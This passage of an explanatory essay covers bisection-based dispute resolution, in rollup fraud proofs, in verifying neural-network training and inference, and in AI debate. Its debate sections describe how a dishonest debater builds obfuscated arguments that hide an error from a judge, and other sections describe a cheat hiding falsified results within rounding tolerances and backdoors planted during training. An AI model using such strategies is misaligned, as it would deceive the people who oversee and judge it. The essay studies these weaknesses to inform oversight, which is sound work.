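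He estimates what the 1.75-day delay would cost users, assuming they could earn 5% a year on their money. With the usual traffic on Arbitrum One, they would lose about 1.4 ETH, which is less than the attacker's 3 ETH bond. Delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH would cost its owner 24 ETH, and if people were trying to withdraw a million ETH at once, they would lose about 200 ETH. The bond is therefore adequate on an ordinary day but much too low in a panic, when an attacker would most like to cause a delay.

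For a rollup that holds billions, theft is worse than a few extra weeks of waiting, which favours Dave. But BoLD already protects Arbitrum One, while Dave's bond and time limits are recommendations in a paper. Shoup also describes a cheaper alternative to both. Once about ten false claims have appeared, the defenders stop playing and post one validity proof of the whole assertion. He estimated in April 2025 that this would cap their total cost at 1.8 ETH, however many false claims follow.

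### Bugs in the referee

The disputes above assume that the contract does exactly what its designers intended. On 17 August 2024, The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported that the foundation had closed disputes on OP Mainnet to the public, about two months after Optimism opened them. Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, confirmed this in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, the plan for the repairs, and wrote that three security audits had found vulnerabilities and that the foundation had restricted new claims to a trusted proposer while OP Labs fixed them. Nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities.

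Several of them would have let a cheat win, or an honest party lose money, without any flaw in the search:

- **The wrong question.** If somebody posted a correct result for block 13, an attacker could counter it with a trace that ran on to block 14. Every step in that trace could be valid.
- **A failed calculation stored as an answer.** For some expensive cryptographic operations, Ethereum does the work and a contract stores the result for use in the dispute. An attacker could pay for too little computation, make the operation fail, and overwrite the correct result with the error.
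- **False input data.** Large pieces of input have to wait through a challenge period before anyone can use them. A missing check let an attacker skip it and insert invalid data.
- **Too little time.** That challenge period was longer than the extra time a player received near the end of the clock. The game would still have reached the right result, but an honest challenger could have lost its bonds.
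- **Unchecked memory.** The Cannon emulator did not check the limits of some memory requests. In theory, a program could have overwritten its own instructions.

The auditors also found that Cannon carried out one MIPS instruction incorrectly. OP Labs rated the bug low severity because its compiler never produced the instruction in a form where the mistake mattered. An honest validator could also fail without being attacked, because it cannot produce the rest of its trace if its emulator runs out of memory. Cannon had about 1.1 gigabytes of memory and did not reuse memory the program had finished with, and it ran out on the test network.

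The fallback protected users' money but delayed their withdrawals. Everyone with a pending withdrawal had to resubmit its proof, so a withdrawal that began six days before the repairs would take 13 days in total. Mofi scheduled the repairs for 11 September, after which anyone could post claims again.

OP Labs had released the system without a full outside audit, reasoning that the trusted fallback would protect users if it failed. It did not ask auditors to review the repairs either. In the replies to *Upgrade Proposal #10*, an OP Labs developer argued that running the system was one of the best ways to gain confidence in it, and noted that the auditors had missed three of the faults under repair. A later commenter doubted that finding those faults had required releasing the system before the audits were complete, and objected that OP Labs had rated the memory bug "High" when the auditors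 had called it "Critical".

L2BEAT's governance team supported the repairs but warned that repeated use of the fallback could damage confidence in the system. It cited an attack described by L2BEAT researcher Luca Donnoh, in which an attacker spends heavily on false claims, then announces that it has found a bug that will make the defenders lose their money. Even if the bug doesn't exist, the honest side may fail to raise its bonds if enough people believe the announcement and don't contribute to the defenders' pool. Pooling therefore depends on people trusting the contract's code as well as the mathematics.

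### Missing input data

An honest validator needs the program's input to compute the trace it defends and to recognise a false result, so optimistic rollups publish their transactions on Ethereum. Arbitrum Nova, a cheaper chain, relies on a committee to supply the data, and its users depend on at least one member doing so honestly. This is part of why Arbitrum recommended keeping Nova's approved list of validators, since users who already trust the committee for the data take on little extra risk by trusting it to check the results as well. Nova also held only about $46 million at the time, against $17 billion on Arbitrum One, and bonds high enough to prevent delays would have been a large share of Nova's total.

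The electricity market in Nehab and Teixeira's experiment would have the same weakness. The company that collects the meter readings posts only a fingerprint and a signature on the blockchain, and sends the readings to the households separately. If it withheld the readings, no household could work out its own bill or contest the company's. The experiment tested only the computation, so every party had the readings.

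### False allies in a debate

Max's trick would also work on a human judge. In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, each answer has a single debater, and zero-sum training penalizes a debater that loses on purpose. The trick becomes a danger when several systems can argue for the same answer. Suppose a second system also recommends Alaska, claiming that Bali's airport has closed, and Bob shows that it is open. The judge may then choose Bali before Alice has mentioned the passport, although Bob has only refuted a bad argument for Alaska.

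Rollups can separate Bob from Max because a deterministic program has exactly one correct trace. Honest parties independently post the same root, and anyone who intends to lie during the search must post a different one. In AI debate, two honest parties may have different good arguments for the same true answer, so the judge cannot identify Alice's real allies by checking whose arguments match hers. The judge could treat each argument separately and reject Alaska only after every argument for it has failed. But then a dishonest party could supply bad arguments for as long as the judge would listen, much as an attacker on a rollup can keep posting false claims.

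## Can bisection settle disputes about what a neural network computed?

A referee can tell an honest party from a dishonest one because a deterministic program has exactly one correct trace. A neural network looks like such a program. Running one means multiplying and adding many numbers in a pattern that the network's design fixes in advance. Training one means repeating a step in which the machine reads a batch of data, measures the network's error, and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers the network learns. The weights and a few running averages make up the state, and each training step turns one state into the next. Two parties who disagree about a trained model should therefore be able to find the first step where their states differ.

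Customers have reasons to want to check what a neural network computed. A company that sells access to a model can quietly substitute a smaller one, and Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAO* that users cannot see which model ran. A hired trainer could stop early or plant a hidden flaw. Cryptographic proofs would catch both, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing one takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program. Bisection would take far less if honest parties always got the same numbers, but rounding often makes their results differ.

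### Two honest parties, two answers

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

- Alice's processor adds from left to right. 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again.
- Bob's processor adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

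Both processors rounded correctly every time. If this sum is one step in a long computation, bisection will lead the referee to it, because Alice and Bob agree on the three numbers and disagree about the total. A referee that adds from left to right gets 100 and rejects Bob, who was honest and whose answer was closer to the exact sum. The argument that an honest party always wins relies on the assumption that only one state can follow the agreed one, but here two can.

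Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combine the partial results in an order that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of differing results. Some machines multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different platforms also turn the same random seed into different random numbers. According to *DiFR* (2025), even one server can give two answers to the same question, because the order of its sums often depends on how many requests it is handling.

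These differences start in the last digits, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests of this on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPUs and settings. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

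The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same hardware and software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work all stayed the same. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that accepts a model's outputs by default and re-runs the disputed ones. It assigns each request to a single GPU design so that the re-run can match the original. But checkers who all have to use the same chip and software are likely to share the same faults.

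### Fixing the order of every sum

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, wrote a library called RepOps that makes different GPUs do the arithmetic in the same order. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute many of these sums at once, but adds the terms within each sum one after another. Alice and Bob would then both get 100, which is less accurate than 101, but the referee only needs their results to match.

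The fixed order wastes some of the GPU's capacity. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer whole models took than with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
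| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

For large matrix multiplications alone, the paper's introduction reports less than 30% overhead, but its benchmarks show about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on another GPU. A client has to pay at least two trainers, so the slowest case in the table costs about 9.5 times as much as one ordinary training run, which is still about a thousandth of the price of a proof.

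With matching results, Verde can search for the disputed step in two phases:

1. Each trainer saves its state at intervals during training and sends the referee the hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs. The trainers then re-run that stretch and save their states more often, and so on until a single training step remains.
2. Each trainer splits that step into its *operators*, such as one matrix multiplication, and sends a hash for each. The hash covers the type of operator, its place in the network, and the numbers that go in and come out. The referee finds the first operator on which the trainers differ.

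In the first phase, the trainers send all the hashes for each level at once instead of halving the interval, so this is not strictly bisection. With 20 saved states per level, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the training in a dispute, and the states take up a few hundred gigabytes for the 8-billion-weight model. Saving 100 states per level cuts the repeated work to about 1% but takes a few terabytes.

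The referee often doesn't have to run any part of the model. If the trainers disagree about which operator comes next, the referee checks the model's design, which the client specified. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for a Merkle proof or checks the output of the earlier operator that produced the input. The referee runs the operator only if the trainers agree on everything except its output, and this takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

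The work of Verde's referee is manageable for a client with a laptop but too much for a smart contract. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that Verde does not directly suit smart contracts because its referee must hold the entire program and compute large matrix multiplications. Arun and colleagues leave a smart-contract version to future work and note that the Ethereum Virtual Machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

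#### From one GPU to many

In Verde, RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, while developers train large models on many GPUs and often use 16-bit numbers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to remove part of this restriction by adding partial results in the same tree-shaped order however many GPUs share the work.

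Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, then trained a model of 1.6 billion weights on a cluster so that anyone can replay any training step on one machine, with an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip, and compare the result bit for bit. They had to fix the order in which GPUs exchange results and the order of the training data, which normally changes with the number of GPUs.

One ordinary machine cannot feasibly replay the whole training run, so Gensyn asks many volunteers to check individual steps. Because no rival trainer takes part, nothing directs volunteers to a false step. A volunteer who checks a tenth of the steps at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding a single altered one. Missing one matters because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

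*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also relies on random checks of a single trainer. Its system records a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random selection of updates, which adds at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-weight model. A cheat can still succeed with some probability, and the fast version assumes the trainer cannot tamper with scrambled software running on its own machine.

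Developers also want reproducible arithmetic for their own purposes, such as finding bugs, and its overhead has been falling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes a server's answers independent of its load. For one 8-billion-weight model, the software initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and by about 34% after further engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers' report on their Chinese model, claims minimal overhead for similar software that covers both training and running the model. But such software makes results repeatable on one type of hardware, and a dispute between strangers may involve several types.

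### Compiling the network for a contract

*opML* was designed to use a smart contract as the referee, so its last step has to be tiny. It avoids most rounding problems by using *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole numbers that stand for fractions on a fixed scale. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, so the order in which each party's GPU adds them doesn't matter. Any remaining floating-point arithmetic is done by software that behaves identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers slightly reduce the model's accuracy. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that integer arithmetic gave bit-identical results across hardware on several real models, including a very large one.

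As on Arbitrum, disputes use a separately compiled version of the program. This version runs on a MIPS machine that can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights takes about 26 gigabytes. The machine also can't use a GPU, so running the whole model inside it would be very slow.

The opML team therefore splits the search into two stages. The parties first bisect over the operators, using their GPUs at full speed. They then translate only the disputed operator into MIPS instructions and bisect those, loading each piece of data by its hash when an instruction needs it. Like BoLD's levels, the split spares the parties from hashing states the dispute will never reach. The team reports that the 7-billion-weight model fits on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. But as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points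 out, the proposal came without experimental results, so nobody can compare its speed with Verde's.

### Accepting small differences

Yao and colleagues took the opposite approach in TAO, presented at a systems conference in 2026. Each party runs the model on its own GPU with the manufacturer's software, and the protocol accepts results that are close enough. To set the allowed difference for each operator, the team ran each model on 50 inputs across four kinds of GPU and tripled the largest gap between the operator's results. On Qwen3-8B, an open language model, the settings that TAO needs added 0.3% to the running time.

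In a dispute, the provider splits the model's operators into consecutive groups. The challenger re-runs the groups and picks the first whose output differs by more than the allowed amount. They repeat this on the chosen group until one operator is left, which takes 11 to 13 rounds when each split is in two. In total, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. The protocol then checks the operator's output against a mathematical bound on rounding error. If the output is within the bound but still looks wrong, a committee re-runs the operator and votes based on the tighter measured limits.

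#### What a cheat can do with the tolerance

On the three-digit machine, a referee that accepts both 100 and 101 has to allow a difference of 1 in each sum. If a computation carries a running total through 50 such sums and a cheat adds 1 to the correct result every time, the final total is 50 too high. Honest rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel, so 50 of them, each of size 1, would typically leave the total off by about 7.

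To check any one of the 50 steps, the referee takes the cheat's total before that step, redoes the sum, and gets a result within 1 of the cheat's. Every step therefore passes, even though the final total is wrong. Bisection works only if a false result must contain at least one step that the referee would reject, and a tolerance removes that guarantee. Small errors can also build up in debates with human judges.

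Yao and colleagues tested this attack by changing the outputs of many operators at once, keeping each change within the limit. They tried to make the model choose a particular wrong label or next token, and sorted these targets into five groups by how far each trailed the model's own choice. The table gives the highest success rate in any group.

| Limit on each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
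|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error that rounding could cause | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Error that rounding should exceed less than once in 1,000 cases | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Limits measured on real GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical bounds. They also caused no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest runs. But only the committee can apply them at the last step, and its verdict is reliable only if most of its members are honest. Refereed delegation was meant to avoid that assumption. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a tolerance-based check on training, also assumes an honest majority, and that whoever sets the tolerance does so honestly.

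The 0% attack success rate for Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about cases where two candidates score almost equally. In the group of targets closest to the model's own choice, the failed attacks narrowed the score gap by an average of 0.77, or 4.2%, so the typical target must have trailed by about 18 points. The cheat could probably have closed a gap of half a point. Gaps that small seem to be common, since reasoning models diverged within 100 tokens when only the hardware and settings changed.

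Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order. The parties would still have to agree on which tokens count as tied, and a cheating party could change whether a token qualifies. New GPUs and software also need new measurements, or an honest party's results could fall outside the limits.

### A correct computation can give a false answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". If the provider secretly ran a cheaper model, Verde or opML can expose the substitution. If the provider ran the promised model, every honest party also gets "Sydney", and the referee accepts it as the model's output even though the capital is Canberra.

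All these methods establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the output is true. Tighter tolerances or faster software would not change that. Similarly, a volunteer who replays a training step of OPEN-1B can confirm that Gensyn used the data it declared, but not that the data are accurate.

In AI debate, the judge wants to know whether an answer is true. Verde could show that a debater's statement came from a particular model, which would help if someone had tampered with the debater. The statement could still be wrong, though. Bisection could test the answer itself only if the question were about a computation, such as what a given program prints.

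### Refereed learning

Two competing parties can help a weak referee judge how well a model matches reality if the referee has some access to reality. Canetti and colleagues call this *refereed learning*. Their example is a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. She can query the models but can't see how they work, and testing one prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them. Two provers offer to help, and at least one is honest.

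In the simplest version, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the true answers are. If the provers agree on everything, she accepts their figures, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, she checks one disputed value herself, which takes at most one experiment, and accepts the remaining values from the prover who was right about it.

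Picking proteins at random fails when the models are almost equally good. If they differ on one protein in a million, a sample of a thousand will probably include none of those proteins. The researcher only needs the proteins on which the models differ, since on all the others they are both right or both wrong. Canetti and colleagues designed a protocol that lets her get a random sample of those proteins from the provers and be confident that neither has rigged it.

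Except with a small fixed probability, she then chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any positive ε. If the better model is wrong on 2% of proteins and ε is 0.1, her choice is wrong on at most 2.2%. She still queries the true answer only once, though message length grows in proportion to 1 + 1/ε². To do as well with a single prover, she would need the true answer for almost every possible input.

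This version counts every prediction as either right or wrong and weights all inputs equally. When errors differ in size and inputs differ in importance, the factor rises to 3 + ε, so the chosen model's average error could be about three times that of the better model.

To achieve this precision, provers who know nothing about the models in advance may have to query them on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the input's length. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol of this kind can avoid exponential work. Their guarantees assume an honest prover, although they expect the guarantees to hold often when both provers are selfish and want opposite outcomes. The researcher must also be able to trust her one experiment, because its result determines which prover she believes about everything else.

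## Why can an error be hidden in an argument but not in a computation?

Bisection leads the referee to a false step even if the honest party hasn't found its opponent's mistake. An honest debater, however, has to say which claim is false, and it cannot do this against the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the dishonest strategy as splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard to solve. The honest debater then knows the answer to the question but not to its parts.

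### The debates between people

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for debate rules that would give honesty a clear advantage, using people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

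Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones until the judge lost track of what remained unanswered. The team therefore added a structure much like bisection. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the opponent's claims. They then debated one disputed claim in the same way, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

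The narrower disputes exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that water would spill because an iceberg's displacement increases when the air inside it escapes. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest side could say "the iceberg" meant only the ice, whose displacement does increase. If the opponent instead denied that the water would spill, it could say "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together.

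The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know which claim the debaters went on to dispute, so it cannot choose the meaning that would help it win. Human debaters cannot be copied, so they went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

The remaining problem was that the rules counted an argument as sound if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes ran into this while arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure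 this second argument was wrong, but could not say where.

### How to lose an error on purpose

In further debates in 2020, Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who were attentive but not experts, so they chose people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument, one with a hidden error, for every physics question they had been studying.

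The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the claim is true and that the claim implies the answer. Since the answer is wrong, at least one of these statements must be false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then supports each statement in the same way.

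Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- A
- if A, then F

If A is true, "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, the claim "A" is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, with even odds. To support "A", the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims:

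- if B, then A
- if "if B, then A", then A

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The debater supports "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third statement C. There are now four claims, and exactly one is false.

Each further round doubles the number of claims without adding an error. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 claims is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true. An honest opponent would be right to call each claim probably true, even though the conclusion is certainly false.

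### Why the judge cannot discount such arguments

The judge of an obfuscated argument sees a long chain of claims. The dishonest debater says an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the conclusion. The honest debater says there must be an error somewhere but cannot point to it.

A long honest argument can look the same to a judge as an obfuscated one, because a dishonest opponent can claim that the honest argument also contains an error nobody can find. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument will be true, and so will almost every claim the judge checks in the obfuscated one.

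Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Length does not, because honest arguments about the same physics questions were also long. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The honest arguments also depended on every claim being true. By their final claims, the two debaters' confidence in a claim differed by at most about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

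An obfuscated argument also does not reflect how the debater reached its answer, but an honest expert often cannot give a layperson the real reasons either. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems uses shortcuts learned from experience and has to replace each one with a longer argument that the judge can follow.

A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would work. For example, a physicist may correctly sense that an approach will make a problem messy but be unable to defend that judgment to someone who has not solved similar problems.

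There is little evidence on how often obfuscated arguments would deceive a judge. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that her team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and concluded from them that a practised debater could produce them. She thought she might notice something odd about such an argument in mechanics, but not in quantum physics. The team had also not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the same debates that obfuscation emerges naturally and is likely in some settings. The logical construction proves that such arguments exist, but not that a debater can always find uncertain claims that sound natural and bear on the question.

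### Why spot checks fail

If nobody can locate the error, the judge might check claims at random. Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its claims to be true, and one is false. A judge who checks ten of them finds the false one 1% of the time. The judge has to check 900 to find it 90% of the time.

Having several errors to find hardly helps the honest debater if the dishonest one spreads them out. Barnes and colleagues describe two debaters who can count something exactly in a small interval but can only estimate the count for a large one. Suppose there are 1,024 small intervals, and the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8. When asked for the count in each half, the dishonest debater adds about 4 to each estimate. The honest debater has only the same rough estimates, so it picks a half at random, and the dishonest debater divides the surplus again. After ten halvings, the surplus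 in the remaining interval averages less than 0.01, so the dishonest debater's count for that interval is almost certainly correct. This resembles the case of the cheat who hid a false neural-network result inside the permitted rounding errors.

Spot checks work when a conclusion can survive some errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If fewer than half really do, at least 17 of her 66 reports are false, and ten random checks will find one of them about 96% of the time. If she says instead that 50 papers support it, a single false report could change the result, and ten checks would find it only 20% of the time. An error is therefore easiest to hide in an argument that needs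 every claim to be true.

Choosing the claims to check more cleverly does not solve the judge's problem either. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies even if the judge has an honest helper, sees the whole argument and can question Alice. For 1,000 claims that must all be true, a judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, needs at least 800 checks. The proof assumes that the judge can learn about a claim only by asking for a human judgement on it, and that each judgement gives no information about the other claims. A physicist who understands how the claims fit together might do better, although Barnes, who understood her Bernoulli argument well, did not.

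Barnes and Christiano drew a discouraging conclusion for the theory of debate. Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the wider class NEXP, whose proofs can be exponentially long, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they have ordinary computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that a debater could verify with its own resources.

### One number, two disputes

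The number 8051 is the product of 83 and 97. Suppose a cheat claims that it is prime, and gives this argument:

1. 8051 has no divisor from 2 to 30.
2. 8051 has no divisor from 31 to 60.
3. 8051 has no divisor from 61 to 89.

The three ranges are enough because a number that is not prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, which for 8051 is about 89.7. If all three claims are true, 8051 is prime.

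An honest party can show that 8051 is not prime without finding a divisor. Fermat proved that if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves 2274, so 8051 is not prime. This *Fermat test* shows that one of the cheat's three claims is false, but not which one.

At this size, the honest party can try all 88 possible divisors. It finds 83 and objects to claim 3. Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The Fermat test still takes a computer a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the primes. The cheat sets the boundaries of its three ranges so that each looks equally likely to contain a divisor. The honest party has to guess which range to challenge, and the cheat splits the chosen range into three again. After ten rounds of guessing, the chance that the honest party is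 still pursuing a false claim is 1 in 59,049.

#### A dispute over the Fermat test

Suppose the parties disagree about the output of the Fermat test on 8051. The honest party reports 2274 and the cheat reports 1. The program computes the remainder when 2^8050 is divided by 8051, which takes 12 steps. It starts from 2, and at each step it squares the current number, doubles the result if the new exponent is odd, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8051.

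| State | Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 15 | 564 |
| 4 | 31 | 163 |
| 5 | 62 | 2416 |
| 6 | 125 | 162 |
| 7 | 251 | 4182 |
| 8 | 503 | 4704 |
| 9 | 1006 | 3468 |
| 10 | 2012 | 6881 |
| 11 | 4025 | 460 |
| 12 | 8050 | 2274 |

The referee asks for states 6, 9, 10 and 11. If the cheat gives the true value each time, the parties agree that state 11 is 460 and disagree about state 12. The referee squares 460, gets 211,600, subtracts 26 × 8051 = 209,326, and is left with 2274. If the cheat had lied about one of these states, the search would have led to an earlier step.

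For a 600-digit number, the test takes about 1,990 steps, so the search takes 11 rounds. The referee has to multiply longer numbers, but the honest party wins in the same way.

#### A belief against a trace

In the dispute over the three ranges, the honest party says that one claim is false but that it cannot tell which. The cheat can likewise say that the honest party made a mistake somewhere in the steps of the Fermat test and that nobody can find it. A judge who accepts this objection from the honest party has no obvious reason to refuse it from the cheat.

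In bisection, neither party can simply deny a claim. A party that denies the output is 2274 must give its own output, then its own state 6, and so on. A cheating party therefore supplies a trace of its own, even if it invents each state when asked. Two traces that start in the same state and end in different states must diverge at some step, and the referee only has to compare them to find it.

In the dispute over the ranges, the honest party has a trace of the Fermat test and the cheat has made claims about divisors, so there are no two traces to compare. The honest party has good reason to believe, correctly, that the cheat's conclusion is false, but cannot tell from this which of the three claims is false.

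The honest party could get a rival trace by running the search for divisors itself. Suppose a program looks for a divisor of 8051 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 89, and records the first one it finds. The cheat says that the program finds none. The referee asks what the program had found after trying every number up to 45, then up to 67, then up to 78, and both parties answer "none" each time. When the referee asks about 83, the honest party says that the program had found 83, while the cheat still says "none". After three more questions, about 80, 81 and 82, the only step left in dispute is the division by 83. The referee divides 8051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and rejects the cheat's claim.

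| | 8051 | A 600-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the Fermat test | 12 | About 1,990 |
| Rounds to settle a dispute about it | 4 | 11 |
| Steps in the search for divisors | 88 | About 10³⁰⁰ |
| Rounds to settle a dispute about it | 7 | About 997, if anyone could answer the questions |

#### Formal language is not enough

Obfuscated arguments can arise even when every claim is exact, although Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident in their earlier work that debate would cope with formal mathematics. Vague words like "the iceberg" did cause trouble in the debates, but the claims about divisors are exact, and so are the 1,024 claims in formal logic. Anyone who could do enough arithmetic would get the same answer about each range.

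Formal mathematics is safer when a debater writes out a complete proof, because a program can then check every line. The cheat writes in the same precise language but states three conclusions without the 10³⁰⁰ divisions that would justify them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that a dispute about prime numbers would defeat a real judge. They made the same argument from a primality test, using RSA-2048, a number of about 600 digits. A judge can learn that finding divisors is very hard, whereas a mistake in the short proof behind a primality test would be easy to find. So if the cheat can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, but the honest party's failure to find a divisor is not evidence that none exists. In the physics debates, the judge didn't know which arguments were hard to search for errors.

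### Five conditions

Bisection worked on the Fermat test because of five facts about the dispute:

1. **One next state.** Each state determines the state that follows it.
2. **An agreed start.** The referee knows the state from which the computation begins.
3. **Two full traces.** Each party commits to one exact state wherever the referee asks.
4. **An affordable trace.** The honest party can compute every state it has to report.
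5. **A reliable referee.** The referee can correctly check any single step.

Canetti and colleagues describe similar conditions when they explain why existing refereed delegation would not help their researcher choose between two models. They write that those protocols are designed for fully specified deterministic computations whose input the referee can read in full. Removing these conditions one at a time shows what each contributes.

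#### Without one next state

Suppose the program picks a random base for the Fermat test instead of always using 2. Alice's copy picks 2 and gets 2274, while Bob's picks 3 and gets 509. Both are honest, and both have shown that 8051 is not prime, but the referee has to reject at least one of them because their results differ. The same would happen if the program's result depended on the time and their machines' clocks differed.

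The remedy is to include the base in the input. Arun and colleagues likewise control randomness in Verde so that at most one of two conflicting operators can be valid.

An argument usually has more than one valid next step. If a passport will not arrive in time for a holiday in Bali, one debater may conclude that the traveller should go elsewhere, and another that the traveller should pay for a faster passport. Neither inference is a mistake, so a judge who found where the arguments diverged would not learn from that who was wrong.

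#### Without an agreed start

In the sixteen-step example, the cheat who worked backwards from 14 to a starting value of 73 lost only because the referee knew that the program started at 1. Without that knowledge, the referee would have two traces, one from 1 to 74 and one from 73 to 14, with no wrong step in either. Kong and colleagues make the starting value checkable by the client by putting the program's input in the first row of the trace.

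In their debates, Barnes and Christiano found that even a short physics question could have more than one reasonable meaning, and the debaters then disagreed about what the problem was rather than about the physics. They appointed a *question-definer*, who answered questions about what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

That remedy settles what a puzzle means but not a dispute about basic assumptions. A reader objected to Barnes and Christiano that the fiercest disagreements are between worldviews that are each nearly self-consistent. A religious believer and an atheist can each reason carefully from their own assumptions and never reach a statement they both accept from which one of them then reasons incorrectly.

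#### Without two full traces

Suppose the parties to the sixteen-step dispute could describe states only roughly. When the referee asks for state 8, the cheat answers "a number between 40 and 60". This description fits both the true state, 44, and 59, the state from which the remaining steps lead to 14.

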